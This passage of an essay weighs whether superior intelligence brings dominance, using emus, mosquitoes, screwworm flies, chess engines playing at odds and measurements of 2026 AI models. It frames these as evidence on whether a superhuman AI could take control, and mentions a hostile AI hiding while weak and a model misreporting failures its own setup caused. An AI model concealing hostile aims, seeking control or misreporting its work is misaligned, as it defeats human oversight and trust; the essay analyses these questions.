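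The shooting began on 2 November, but the first birds were out of range and scattered. Two days later the gunners lay in wait near a dam as more than a thousand emus approached, but the gun jammed after killing about a dozen. Meredith then had a gun mounted on a truck, which couldn't catch the birds and shook too much for anyone to aim. By 8 November the soldiers had fired about 2,500 rounds. Estimates of the number of emus killed ranged from 50 to several hundred. Pearce, facing ridicule, withdrew the guns.

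The farmers complained, and the soldiers returned within days and had more success. When the army recalled Meredith in December, he reported 986 confirmed kills from 9,860 rounds. That is exactly ten rounds per bird, which looks more like an estimate than a count. He also claimed that another 2,500 emus had died of their wounds. The confirmed kills amount to about 5 percent of the flock, or about 17 percent with the wounded included. A 5 percent loss is small for a bird that can lay about ten eggs in a clutch.

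Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, used the story in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk against fears that a superhuman AI would take control of the world. In his telling, Australia sent motorised troops, the emus scattered, and the birds won. He also says that the physicist Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have made an unwilling cat get into its carrier. He argues that a vast lead in intelligence may be of little use against a simple creature that won't cooperate.

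Both examples stop too early. Hawking could have asked somebody with strong arms and thick gloves, and people get cats to the vet every day. In Australia, the state later paid bounties to anyone who shot emus, covering 57,034 birds in six months of 1934, about 58 times Meredith's confirmed total. The hunters had ordinary rifles, but there were many of them, they knew the country, and they could go out whenever emus turned up. Farmers and the state also put up fences. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, hunters and settlers had wiped out smaller kinds of emu in the early nineteenth century without the army's help.

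The episode is weak evidence that emus can resist people, and somewhat better evidence that a cleverer party's first plan may be bad. Meredith's guns were designed for use against massed soldiers, and nobody had tried them on birds that run at 50 kilometres an hour and scatter. The government was able to try something else because the emus could not punish it for failing. A cleverer party with only one attempt, or facing an opponent able to punish failure, would have been in a worse position. The bounties do not refute this part of Cegłowski's argument.

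Even the bounties only eased the problem. Farmers asked for the army again in the 1940s, and emus are still common across much of mainland Australia. It is hard to say whether people could get rid of them, because nobody has wanted it enough to pay for it.

### Mosquitoes

Humans have not brought malaria under control. *Anopheles* mosquitoes spread the malaria parasite through their bites, and the World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2025* estimated that the disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. Governments and charities have fought these mosquitoes for over a century by draining swamps, using insecticides and providing treated bed nets.

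People have had some success against mosquitoes and malaria. In the 1930s an African malaria mosquito became established in Brazil and caused severe epidemics. Thousands of workers searched houses and pools over a huge area, and by 1940 they had removed the species from the country. Elsewhere people have stopped the disease without eliminating the mosquitoes that carry it. The United States, for example, has had no regular malaria transmission since the early 1950s but still has *Anopheles* mosquitoes.

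Mosquitoes have survived attempts to control them in Africa, largely because they breed quickly. A female may lay a hundred or more eggs at a time, and her offspring can lay their own within a few weeks, so killing half of all mosquitoes achieves little if the survivors replace them in a month.

Fast breeding also speeds up evolution. Suppose one mosquito in a million can survive an insecticide that kills nine in ten of the others in every generation. The ratio of resistant to non-resistant mosquitoes grows tenfold each generation, so the two groups are equal in number after six generations. That takes mosquitoes a few months, but it would take elephants 150 years, at about 25 years per generation. In the field, resistance spreads more slowly because many mosquitoes never touch the insecticide, but it has still spread through much of Africa. To stay dominant, humans have to overcome whatever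 response the weaker species makes, and natural selection can produce a response even in a species that understands nothing.

The fight against malaria has arguably been underfunded, since spending is less than half of what the World Health Organization considers necessary. New methods may also help. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) altered a gene that female *Anopheles* need to develop normally and attached it to a *gene drive*, a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all offspring instead of half. Caged populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations. If gene drives work as well in the wild, people may one day be able to exterminate malaria mosquitoes. They have not yet done so, despite having had strong reason to for a century.

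### A fly that came back

People have done much better against one insect, the New World screwworm. The female fly lays her eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and the maggots eat living flesh. They can kill an untreated cow within a couple of weeks.

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, realised that because a female fly usually mates only once, she will leave no offspring if her partner is sterile. His colleagues bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft. The method eradicated the flies from the island of Curaçao in 1954, then from Florida, and eventually from the rest of the United States, Mexico and Central America as far as Panama.

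Hunting gets harder as animals become scarce, but releasing sterile males becomes more effective as the wild population shrinks. Let *N* be the number of wild males, *S* the number of sterile males released in each generation, and *R* the factor by which the population would grow if every mating were fertile. Only a fraction *N*/(*N* + *S*) of matings are fertile, so the next generation has *R* × *N*²/(*N* + *S*) males. With a million wild males, nine million sterile ones and *R* equal to 5, the number of wild males falls from 1,000,000 to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and finally zero.

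The population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*R* − 1) × *N*, which here is four million. With three million sterile males, the wild population would grow by a quarter in the first generation, and the same release would have less effect in each later generation. So the campaign had to maintain a barrier of sterile flies across eastern Panama to stop stray females from re-establishing the population further north.

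In 2023 the barrier failed, and cases in Panama rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500. The fly spread through Central America, partly on cattle that smugglers trucked north, and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. The only working factory made about 100 million flies a week. A Mexican plant that could have made several times as many had closed years earlier, when it no longer seemed necessary. In September 2025 Mexico confirmed a case in the state of Nuevo León, less than 70 miles from Texas. By then the United States had closed its border to Mexican cattle and was planning new factories.

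People had kept the fly out for decades and could still sterilise it as easily as before, but their control lasted only as long as somebody kept paying for sterile flies and inspecting cattle.

### Exterminating, excluding and directing

These cases involve three different powers: *exterminating* a species (leaving no members alive), *excluding* it from a place, and *directing* it (deciding what its living members do, such as where they graze or which of them breed). The combination of powers people have varies widely between species.

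| | Exterminate | Exclude | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoths | Yes, perhaps with help from the climate | Only by killing them | No |
| Cattle | Wild ancestor extinct | Yes | Yes |
| Emus | On some islands | Partly, with fences and rifles | No |
| Malaria mosquitoes | No | From some countries | No |
| Screwworm flies | No | From North America for decades, now in doubt | Only in whom they mate with |

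Humans can wipe out a species and still have only limited dominance over it. Ice-age hunters could empty a continent of mammoths but could not have made one carry a load. They probably did not intend to wipe them out either. Each band killed what it needed, and after many lifetimes the species was gone.

Directing animals is the most demanding form of control for the stronger party, which has to understand what the animals want and keep up the effort every day. The animals also have to stay alive, so their keeper has a reason to look after them. Extermination requires only that deaths exceed births for long enough.

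People can also use their power to let animals return. Svenning and colleagues report that since the 1960s Europe's wolves have multiplied about 19-fold and its red deer more than fourfold, largely because people now tolerate them. These recoveries have led to demands to reduce some of the species again, and there are similar arguments over deer in North America and kangaroos in Australia. Unlike mosquito numbers, wolf and deer numbers now depend heavily on what voters and farmers will accept.

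Whether people can control a species depends far more on its body size, numbers and speed of breeding than on its intelligence. Mosquitoes are much less intelligent than mammoths but harder to control. Humans are large, take decades to mature and seldom grow in number by more than 3 or 4 percent a year, so on these traits they are close to mammoths. Unlike mammoths, they can see a decline coming and organise against it.

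### Elephants, moths, chimpanzees and leopards

AI Impacts' objection that elephants don't dominate moths looks less strange given that humans don't dominate most moths either. A big lead in intelligence gives little control over small animals that exist in enormous numbers. Elephants and moths also rarely want the same thing. An elephant that flattens a tree destroys the home of the caterpillars on it, but it has nothing to gain by controlling them. Because their interests rarely conflict, we can learn little from the elephant's lack of dominance about which animal would win if they did.

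Leopards eat chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would benefit from controlling leopards. Although chimpanzees are the cleverer animal, they come nowhere near doing so. Researchers in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains once saw a group of chimpanzees take a cub from a leopard's den and kill it, but chimpanzees have never cleared a forest of leopards. This is a good objection to any claim that the more intelligent species always prevails.

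This is a weaker objection to the claim that intelligence brings dominance above some level. One commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* sets that level at making better weapons than other animals have, and thinks a bow is enough. Below that level, a large brain mostly uses energy for little benefit. Another commenter thinks shelter and stored food come first and lead to weapons.

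Such a threshold does not require a sudden change in the mind. In the invented example, species A keeps losing to B as its conversion rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and an observer who looked only at results would conclude that planning was useless. But A wins once the rate rises a little further. Chimpanzees, which crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, may have a low conversion rate.

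The harm from fighting could produce the same effect. The commenters also discuss the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised to explain why animals so often back down. Two rivals want something worth *V*, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that does *C* worth of harm. When *C* is greater than *V*, the population settles into a state where a fraction *V*/*C* fight all-out and the rest give way. If food is worth 2 and an injury does 10 worth of harm, a fifth of the population fights. When *C* is less than *V*, the whole population fights.

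The model describes evenly matched members of one species, so it applies only loosely to fights between apes and cats. But it does suggest why a group of chimpanzees that could kill a leopard usually leaves it alone, since the harm from one deep bite may outweigh the benefit of killing it. A spear, especially one thrown from a safe distance, makes injury less likely, so fights that weren't worth the risk become routine.

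The threshold reply is hard to test because whenever a clever animal fails to dominate, a defender can say it was not clever enough. Testing it requires evidence from species close to the threshold, and the extinctions provide some. Svenning and colleagues note that earlier humans, such as Neanderthals, were capable hunters of very large animals for hundreds of thousands of years. These earlier humans may have caused some extinctions in Africa and Eurasia, but severe losses across whole continents came only with *Homo sapiens*, and in South America only after a new spear point spread.

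Several kinds of human hunted big game, but it was the arrival of our own species on one landmass after another that was followed by mass extinction. This comparison partly answers the objection that human dominance is a sample of one. It also makes raw brainpower unlikely to be the threshold for dominance, because Neanderthal brains were as large as ours. Svenning and colleagues point instead to growing populations and better techniques, which fits the view that shared knowledge contributed much to human dominance.

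The prey's own abilities may also have mattered. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* reports that mammals with smaller brains were more likely to die out. If that is right, intelligence helped animals survive people even where it came nowhere near letting them resist. Mammoths had large brains but bred as slowly as elephants do, and they still died out.

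## Chess engines that start without a piece: how much skill offsets how much material

The animal cases show who prevailed, but not how much of one advantage makes up for the lack of another, because nobody can rerun the arrival of hunters in South America with blunter spears or cleverer prey. Chess allows something closer to a measurement. To make an unequal game interesting, the stronger player can give *odds*, which means starting without one or more pieces. A chess program can play the same person at different odds as often as that person likes.

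Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, which makes 39 points for a full set of pieces. An engine that gives knight odds therefore starts with 36 points against 39.

An *Elo rating* measures skill. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, and a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)). The expected score is 0.5 for equal players, 0.24 for a player rated 200 points lower, and 1/11, or about 0.09, for one rated 400 points lower. International masters usually have ratings of around 2400 and grandmasters 2500 or more. The formula can also express a piece's value in rating points. If a player with an extra knight averages 0.5 per game against an opponent rated 600 points higher, the knight is worth 600 points to that player.

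### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 the blogger titotal, whose chess rating was about 1100, described games against Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* The program has an estimated rating of 3549, and the Elo formula gives a player rated 1100 one chance in 1.3 million of beating it in an ordinary game.

With an extra queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, the amateur won two games and lost two. With an extra rook, the amateur lost about 20 games before the first draw and played another 30 before the first win, a win rate of roughly one in fifty. The amateur also played a few games with an extra knight and lost them all badly.

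The amateur won by playing safely and trading pieces. At queen odds the amateur began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. Once both sides had traded off their knights and bishops, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped less because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. Stockfish therefore played the opening with effectively equal forces, and it had usually won back most of the deficit before the rook came into play.

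By the usual count, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet the win rate fell from one in two to one in fifty. Part of that gap may be luck, since four games are very few, but the gap also shows how crude the point values are.

The essay was titotal's reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster and argued that the amateur cannot expect to win. In it, titotal answered that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and concluded that for any level of intelligence, some shortage of resources makes the task too hard.

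It also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says a knight is worth more rating points to stronger players. By his estimate, it is worth around a thousand points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, 300 to one rated 1100 and only 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that starting with one more or less hardly matters.

### An engine that expects perfect replies

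Critics objected that Stockfish was a poor choice. Its developers had tuned it for games that start level, and it chooses the move that works best against the best possible defence. An engine that is a queen down loses to the best defence whatever it plays, so this rule does little to favour moves that would confuse a person. The essay partly anticipates this objection, saying that a human grandmaster, who can think about an opponent's psychology, might have done better at rook odds.

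The blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited but doesn't exploit anyone either. Against somebody who always plays rock, playing paper every time is better, but the opponent may notice and switch to scissors.

Suppose a chess engine that is a rook down can either play a quiet move, which leaves it a 20 percent chance of winning, or set a trap. With the trap, its chance is 5 percent if the opponent finds the right reply and 60 percent if not. An engine programmed to assume perfect replies rates the trap at 5 percent and plays the quiet move. But against an opponent who misses the right reply half the time, the trap gives a winning chance of (60 + 5)/2, or 32.5 percent. The trap is the better choice whenever the opponent misses the right reply more than about 27 percent of the time.

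Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, built this idea into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess mainly by playing against itself. Leela searches a tree of possible continuations and keeps returning to the moves that turn out well for the side playing them. With Joshi's change, it does this for the opponent's moves only during the first few visits to a position. After that, it keeps sampling the opponent's replies in the proportions reached so far. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while the engine analyses its own moves as deeply as before.

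Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with a fallible opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 percent | 37 percent |
| 800 | 35 percent | 58 percent |
| 20,000 | 25 percent | 82 percent |

With the ordinary method, more calculation eventually made the engine worse at odds chess because it played more like an engine in a level game, whereas the new method let it keep improving as it calculated more. Leela's odds versions gained about 150 rating points against people online after the switch to the new method.

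Beating a weaker opponent from behind is therefore partly a separate ability from playing good chess, and Stockfish's rating of 3549 measured only the latter. In the 2023 experiment, an amateur played an engine that was superhuman at ordinary chess but had never practised coming from behind against a weaker player, which was the ability that mattered most.

### The engines trained for odds

Besides changing the search, Leela's developers trained its network further for odds games. When they first removed pieces from the standard engine's starting position, it played worse as the handicap grew. Missing bishops were a particular problem, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), because the network evaluated positions as if the bishops were still there. The developers then trained the network on knight-odds games between an earlier version of Leela and a program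 that imitates strong human players, according to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024). Joshi reports that such networks were trained on about 200,000 games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero, the 2017 program whose method Leela copies.

The improvement was large. An early version that gave queen odds performed at about 1800 in rapid games on the website Lichess, according to the project's post *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By December 2024 the figure was between 2000 and 2700, depending on the speed of the game. The amateur of 2023 had a Lichess rapid rating of 1600. By the Elo formula, such a player would score about 24 percent against the early version and 9 percent against an opponent rated 2000, instead of the 90 percent achieved against Stockfish. (The essay mentions no clock, and unlimited time would have helped the human.)

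Leela also beat a grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, at knight odds, winning 14 of 18 games with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. Before these networks existed, the best result by an engine giving knight odds to grandmasters in games of this length was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

The main results since then, with two handicaps and several speeds, are these:

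| Handicap | Time for each human player | Opponent | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83 percent |
| Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 | 88 percent |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75 percent |
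| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Players averaging 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71 percent |

Nakamura is among the best blitz players in the world, and his 12.5 percent was well above what other members of the top 50 had managed. They had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura later played 14 games at rook odds and lost 9.5 to 4.5, even though he had the first move in eight of them. He had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

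The slow games in the last row come from an event at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, which Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes. Seventeen players, including two international masters, took rook odds. They played on real boards for prize money, with organisers present to prevent cheating. Leela ran on a home computer with a gaming graphics card, played up to twelve games at once and moved at blitz speed.

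Without a rook, Leela scored 22 points from 31 games, which corresponds to a lead of 155 rating points over the field and a performance rating of 2321. That may be an underestimate, because twelve of the seventeen opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. Leela also gave away half-points because its settings are meant for opponents strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds. When the opening goes badly, it readily repeats moves for a draw, even against someone it would probably beat. Against the titled players, who were less willing to accept a draw, it performed at 2417.

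In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the odds engines on his own computers, offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, which allowed three minutes a side and no extra time, so Kaufman added one second a move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, came out ahead, winning by 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close.

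Leela had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one made for rook odds. A second challenge, with both of Leela's knights missing, opened on 21 March 2026. Kaufman expected that only a player rated about 2700 or higher would again be able to win the prize.

### How people lose a winning position

A person with an extra rook should always win with correct play. Leela can therefore avoid losing only if the person makes mistakes, and its skill consists of making those mistakes more likely.

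One way an engine can offset missing material is to refuse trades. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples of Leela retreating a piece to a worse square rather than exchanging it. Kaufman says it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, although the difference is one point in both cases. He says refusing trades also works against other engines, disagreeing with another forum member who thought it worked only against people.

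Leela also chooses unusual pawn formations that its opponents have rarely seen, which makes their experience less useful. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, writes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than maintaining the tension. The side with less material often has to accept an even worse position, for instance by sacrificing more pawns, to have any chance of winning.

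Lichess calculates a player's accuracy by checking each move with Stockfish. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97 percent. This is partly true by definition, since a player who never lets a winning position slip will score high. The losers' scores are more informative. Some players lost with 90 to 92 percent, so playing mostly good moves was not enough to keep the advantage of an extra rook. The typical loser gave back the advantage gradually, made one serious error that levelled the game, and was then outplayed.

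The longer a game lasts, the more likely a player is to make a serious error. If the chance of one is 2 percent on each move, a player has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent, chance of getting through 40 moves without one. Over 70 moves, the chance falls to 24 percent. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the people who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average, and they often failed to win endgames in which they were a whole piece ahead.

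Time pressure adds to the human players' difficulty. Giving rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters but 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that the quality of play usually differs by about 500 points between those speeds, so the gap of nearly 600 suggests that playing fast hurts people somewhat more when they are defending an extra piece in complicated positions.

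In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little, because people playing that fast blunder through simple oversight, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that the engine's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. He said he used blitz because titled players will not play long games for small prizes and because cheating is harder to spot in long games. He also conceded that at full queen odds a person usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

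The objection holds for the headline scores against Nakamura and the top 50. Kaufman thinks Nakamura would be about level at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games at knight odds with an hour a side, under terms set out in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). He led 4 to 3 before the last game, according to a message by Kaufman quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). But the Jerusalem players still lost with an extra rook and 90 minutes each.

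A much weaker player, an amateur in Kaufman's forum thread, used a different defence. He played 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds, drawing five and losing nine. In the draws he published, he locked the pawns together so that neither side could break through, then moved his king back and forth between two squares while Leela manoeuvred behind its own lines. One of these games lasted 125 moves. Leela's skill lies in choosing good moves, and a blocked position offers few useful choices. The method gave up any hope of using the extra rook to win, but that may be worthwhile for a player who only needs to avoid losing.

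### The price of a piece

Kaufman estimates the rating at which a person would break even in slow games, with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move:

| Leela starts without | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| A knight | About 2600 |
| A rook | About 2400 |
| Two knights | Closer to 2000, for established adult players |

The last figure is the least reliable. Leela's performance rating was only 1743 in five games without two knights, and Kaufman discounts that result because three of the games were against underrated 12- and 13-year-olds.

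If Leela in an ordinary game is about as strong as Stockfish was in 2023, with a rating of roughly 3550, a knight offsets about 950 rating points of skill and a rook about 1150. The comparison with human ratings is loose because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. The knight figure is close to Kaufman's older estimate that a knight is worth 1000 points to an international master.

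Kaufman also argues that the beginner's values apply to endgames and not to the starting position, where he would count a knight as 3 units, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. On his scale, starting without a knight lowers Leela's rating by about 950 points, or more than 300 per unit. Giving up a rook instead of a knight lowers it by another 200 points for one more unit, and giving up two knights instead of a rook lowers it by a further 400 for two. The loss per unit is largest for the first piece and seems fairly steady after that.

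The rating gap that offsets a given amount of material varies from one kind of game to another. In December 2024 the project's rule of thumb for its online games was only about 70 rating points for each point of material. Most of those games were much faster, and people gain less from an extra piece when they have less time to think. The rule also covered far larger handicaps, up to a queen and two rooks.

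In the 2023 experiment, winning one game in fifty against Stockfish meant performing at about 2870 by the formula, though titotal gives 2750. Even on the lower figure, a rook was worth 1,650 points to a player rated 1100. The Jerusalem players, at 2166, gained only about 1,230 points from a rook. Under Kaufman's rule, they should have gained more than the amateur, because weaker players benefit less from extra material. The most likely explanation is that Stockfish lost hundreds of points of its advantage by playing as if the amateur would never make a mistake.

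The essay's general conclusion survives, because an engine left with a bare king would lose to almost anybody. Few people would deny that some handicap is too great, but they disagree about where the limit lies. In chess, that limit moved a long way in about two years, and moving it didn't require an engine that was better at ordinary chess. In the queen-odds result of 2023, as in Major Meredith's first week against the emus, the stronger side failed to use its strength in the right way, so the result did not set a fixed limit on what an engine could do without a queen.

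### What the board leaves out

In chess, neither player can gain new pieces except by moving a pawn across the whole board, where it becomes a queen. An engine that starts without a rook can therefore make up for the loss only through its opponent's errors. The hunters who wiped out large mammals, by contrast, could make spears. Skill may offset a much larger disadvantage in contests where the cleverer side can also build things.

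Both players also see the whole board and know that a game has begun. As titotal admits, the real world has secret information, new technology, defections and betrayal, and all of these favour the more intelligent side. A reader commented under the essay that a hostile AI would be unlikely to announce itself while at its weakest. Chess players also take turns, so a player who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the other to move.

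Other differences favour the side with more resources. An engine without its rook still has 34 of the 39 points, or 87 percent of its opponent's material, and in a real conflict the imbalance could be much greater. Leela's odds versions had also practised, playing over a million games online by December 2025 on top of the training games against an imitation of human play, and losing a game did them no harm. Their tricks depend on a good model of the mistakes people make at chess, and a newcomer to another kind of conflict might have no such model and only one attempt.

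Finally, the rules forbid people to use an engine, and Kaufman withheld his prize from anyone suspected of doing so. A person with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would be unlikely to lose to Leela. Outside chess, nothing prevents people from getting that kind of help, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with humans might defeat a more intelligent one that doesn't. People would have to be able to rely on the cooperating AI to keep giving good advice.

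## The uneven abilities of AI models, measured

A chess engine's abilities are easy to describe, because it plays chess far better than any person and does nothing else. General AI models are harder to describe, since the same model may write software, prove theorems and design a website, but misjudge what a reader would enjoy.

In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, traces the idea of such jagged profiles to a study co-written by the business professor Ethan Mollick. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. In 2024 the best models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, but Toner says the same models struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When a software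 engineer told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

Metz notes that many of those failings have disappeared, so a profile of AI abilities needs dates. In autumn 2026, the best models were better than the best people at some kinds of work and worse than ordinary professionals at others.

### Mathematics and hacking

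Mathematical proof is the clearest case of superhuman ability. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came via Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It uses Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same month, has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

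Hacking is also among the models' strongest abilities. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, describes a test on a company network called Zero Energy. The institute's researchers built the network, reviewed its design for security and planted no way in, so a model had to find weaknesses they had missed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both got through. The testers had switched off the safeguards that limit such behaviour in the public versions.

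Standard tests have become too easy to measure these abilities well. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires.

The leading models also have different strengths. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale and computes separate scores for some fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across their 206 professional tasks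 but still call it bad at software engineering.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the new model at 41.3 percent, about twice the score of any other model in its table.

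The AI's score of 41.3 percent doesn't show how far it is behind a typical professional, because there is no human score to compare it with. A second human freelancer would not score 100 percent. If two equally good freelancers never tied, each would beat the other on half of the projects, so the AI could be fairly close to a typical professional. If judges often call two good pieces of work equal, a second freelancer would score well above 50 percent, and the AI would be further behind.

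### Office work and judgement

Epoch AI also tests models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Each task has a list of things that Epoch would expect from an employee, and only a score of 100 percent means Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

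The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures, which its own setup had caused, as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but drew a chart so crowded that readers would have missed the point.

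In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about level on Epoch's scale, which combines results from different tests. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

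"None on any task" is a slightly unfair summary, because Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably in one try most of the time. Models will tend to do poorly on a test that drops the tasks they master.

The standard is also all or nothing, so models could suddenly start producing acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 82 percent, the model meets all ten about 14 percent of the time, and if it is 98 percent, about 82 percent of the time. Real mistakes cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but a model could go from nearly useless without supervision to mostly reliable while its average score rose by 16 points.

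Models look weakest at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The paper kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly that one was better. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with those choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

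Guessing on 92 pairs would give an average score of 50 percent, give or take about 5 points, so even 60 percent is barely distinguishable from luck. The test also counts the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. But nothing in these results suggests that the models have such judgement.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found a milder form of the same weakness. He asks whether the model counts as an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and answers "almost". He had Fable 5.2 recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It read Auden's published scholarship, wrote about 35 major works and built the website, which he thinks would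 have taken people months. He and other AI models found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When Mollick complained, the model fixed each problem within minutes, but it had relied on his taste to notice them, as a hunter relies on a dog's nose to find game.

### Handling objects

Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, where there is less evidence. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

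Anthropic ran the test itself and gives no human score. The test also used a simulation, which leaves out much of what makes handling objects hard, such as worn joints and things that slip or bend. The result is good evidence that AI models are quickly getting better at controlling a robot, but it tells us little about how soon a machine could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Putting the scores on one scale

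Anthropic's results for three models, in percent, show how hard it is to read a profile from raw scores:

| Kind of work | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 89.3 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Expert exam questions, with tools | 74.2 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Reading charts | 73.4 | 44.8 | 71.0 |
| Simulated robot tasks | 64.9 | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Business workflows | 51.4 | 31.4 | 41.4 |
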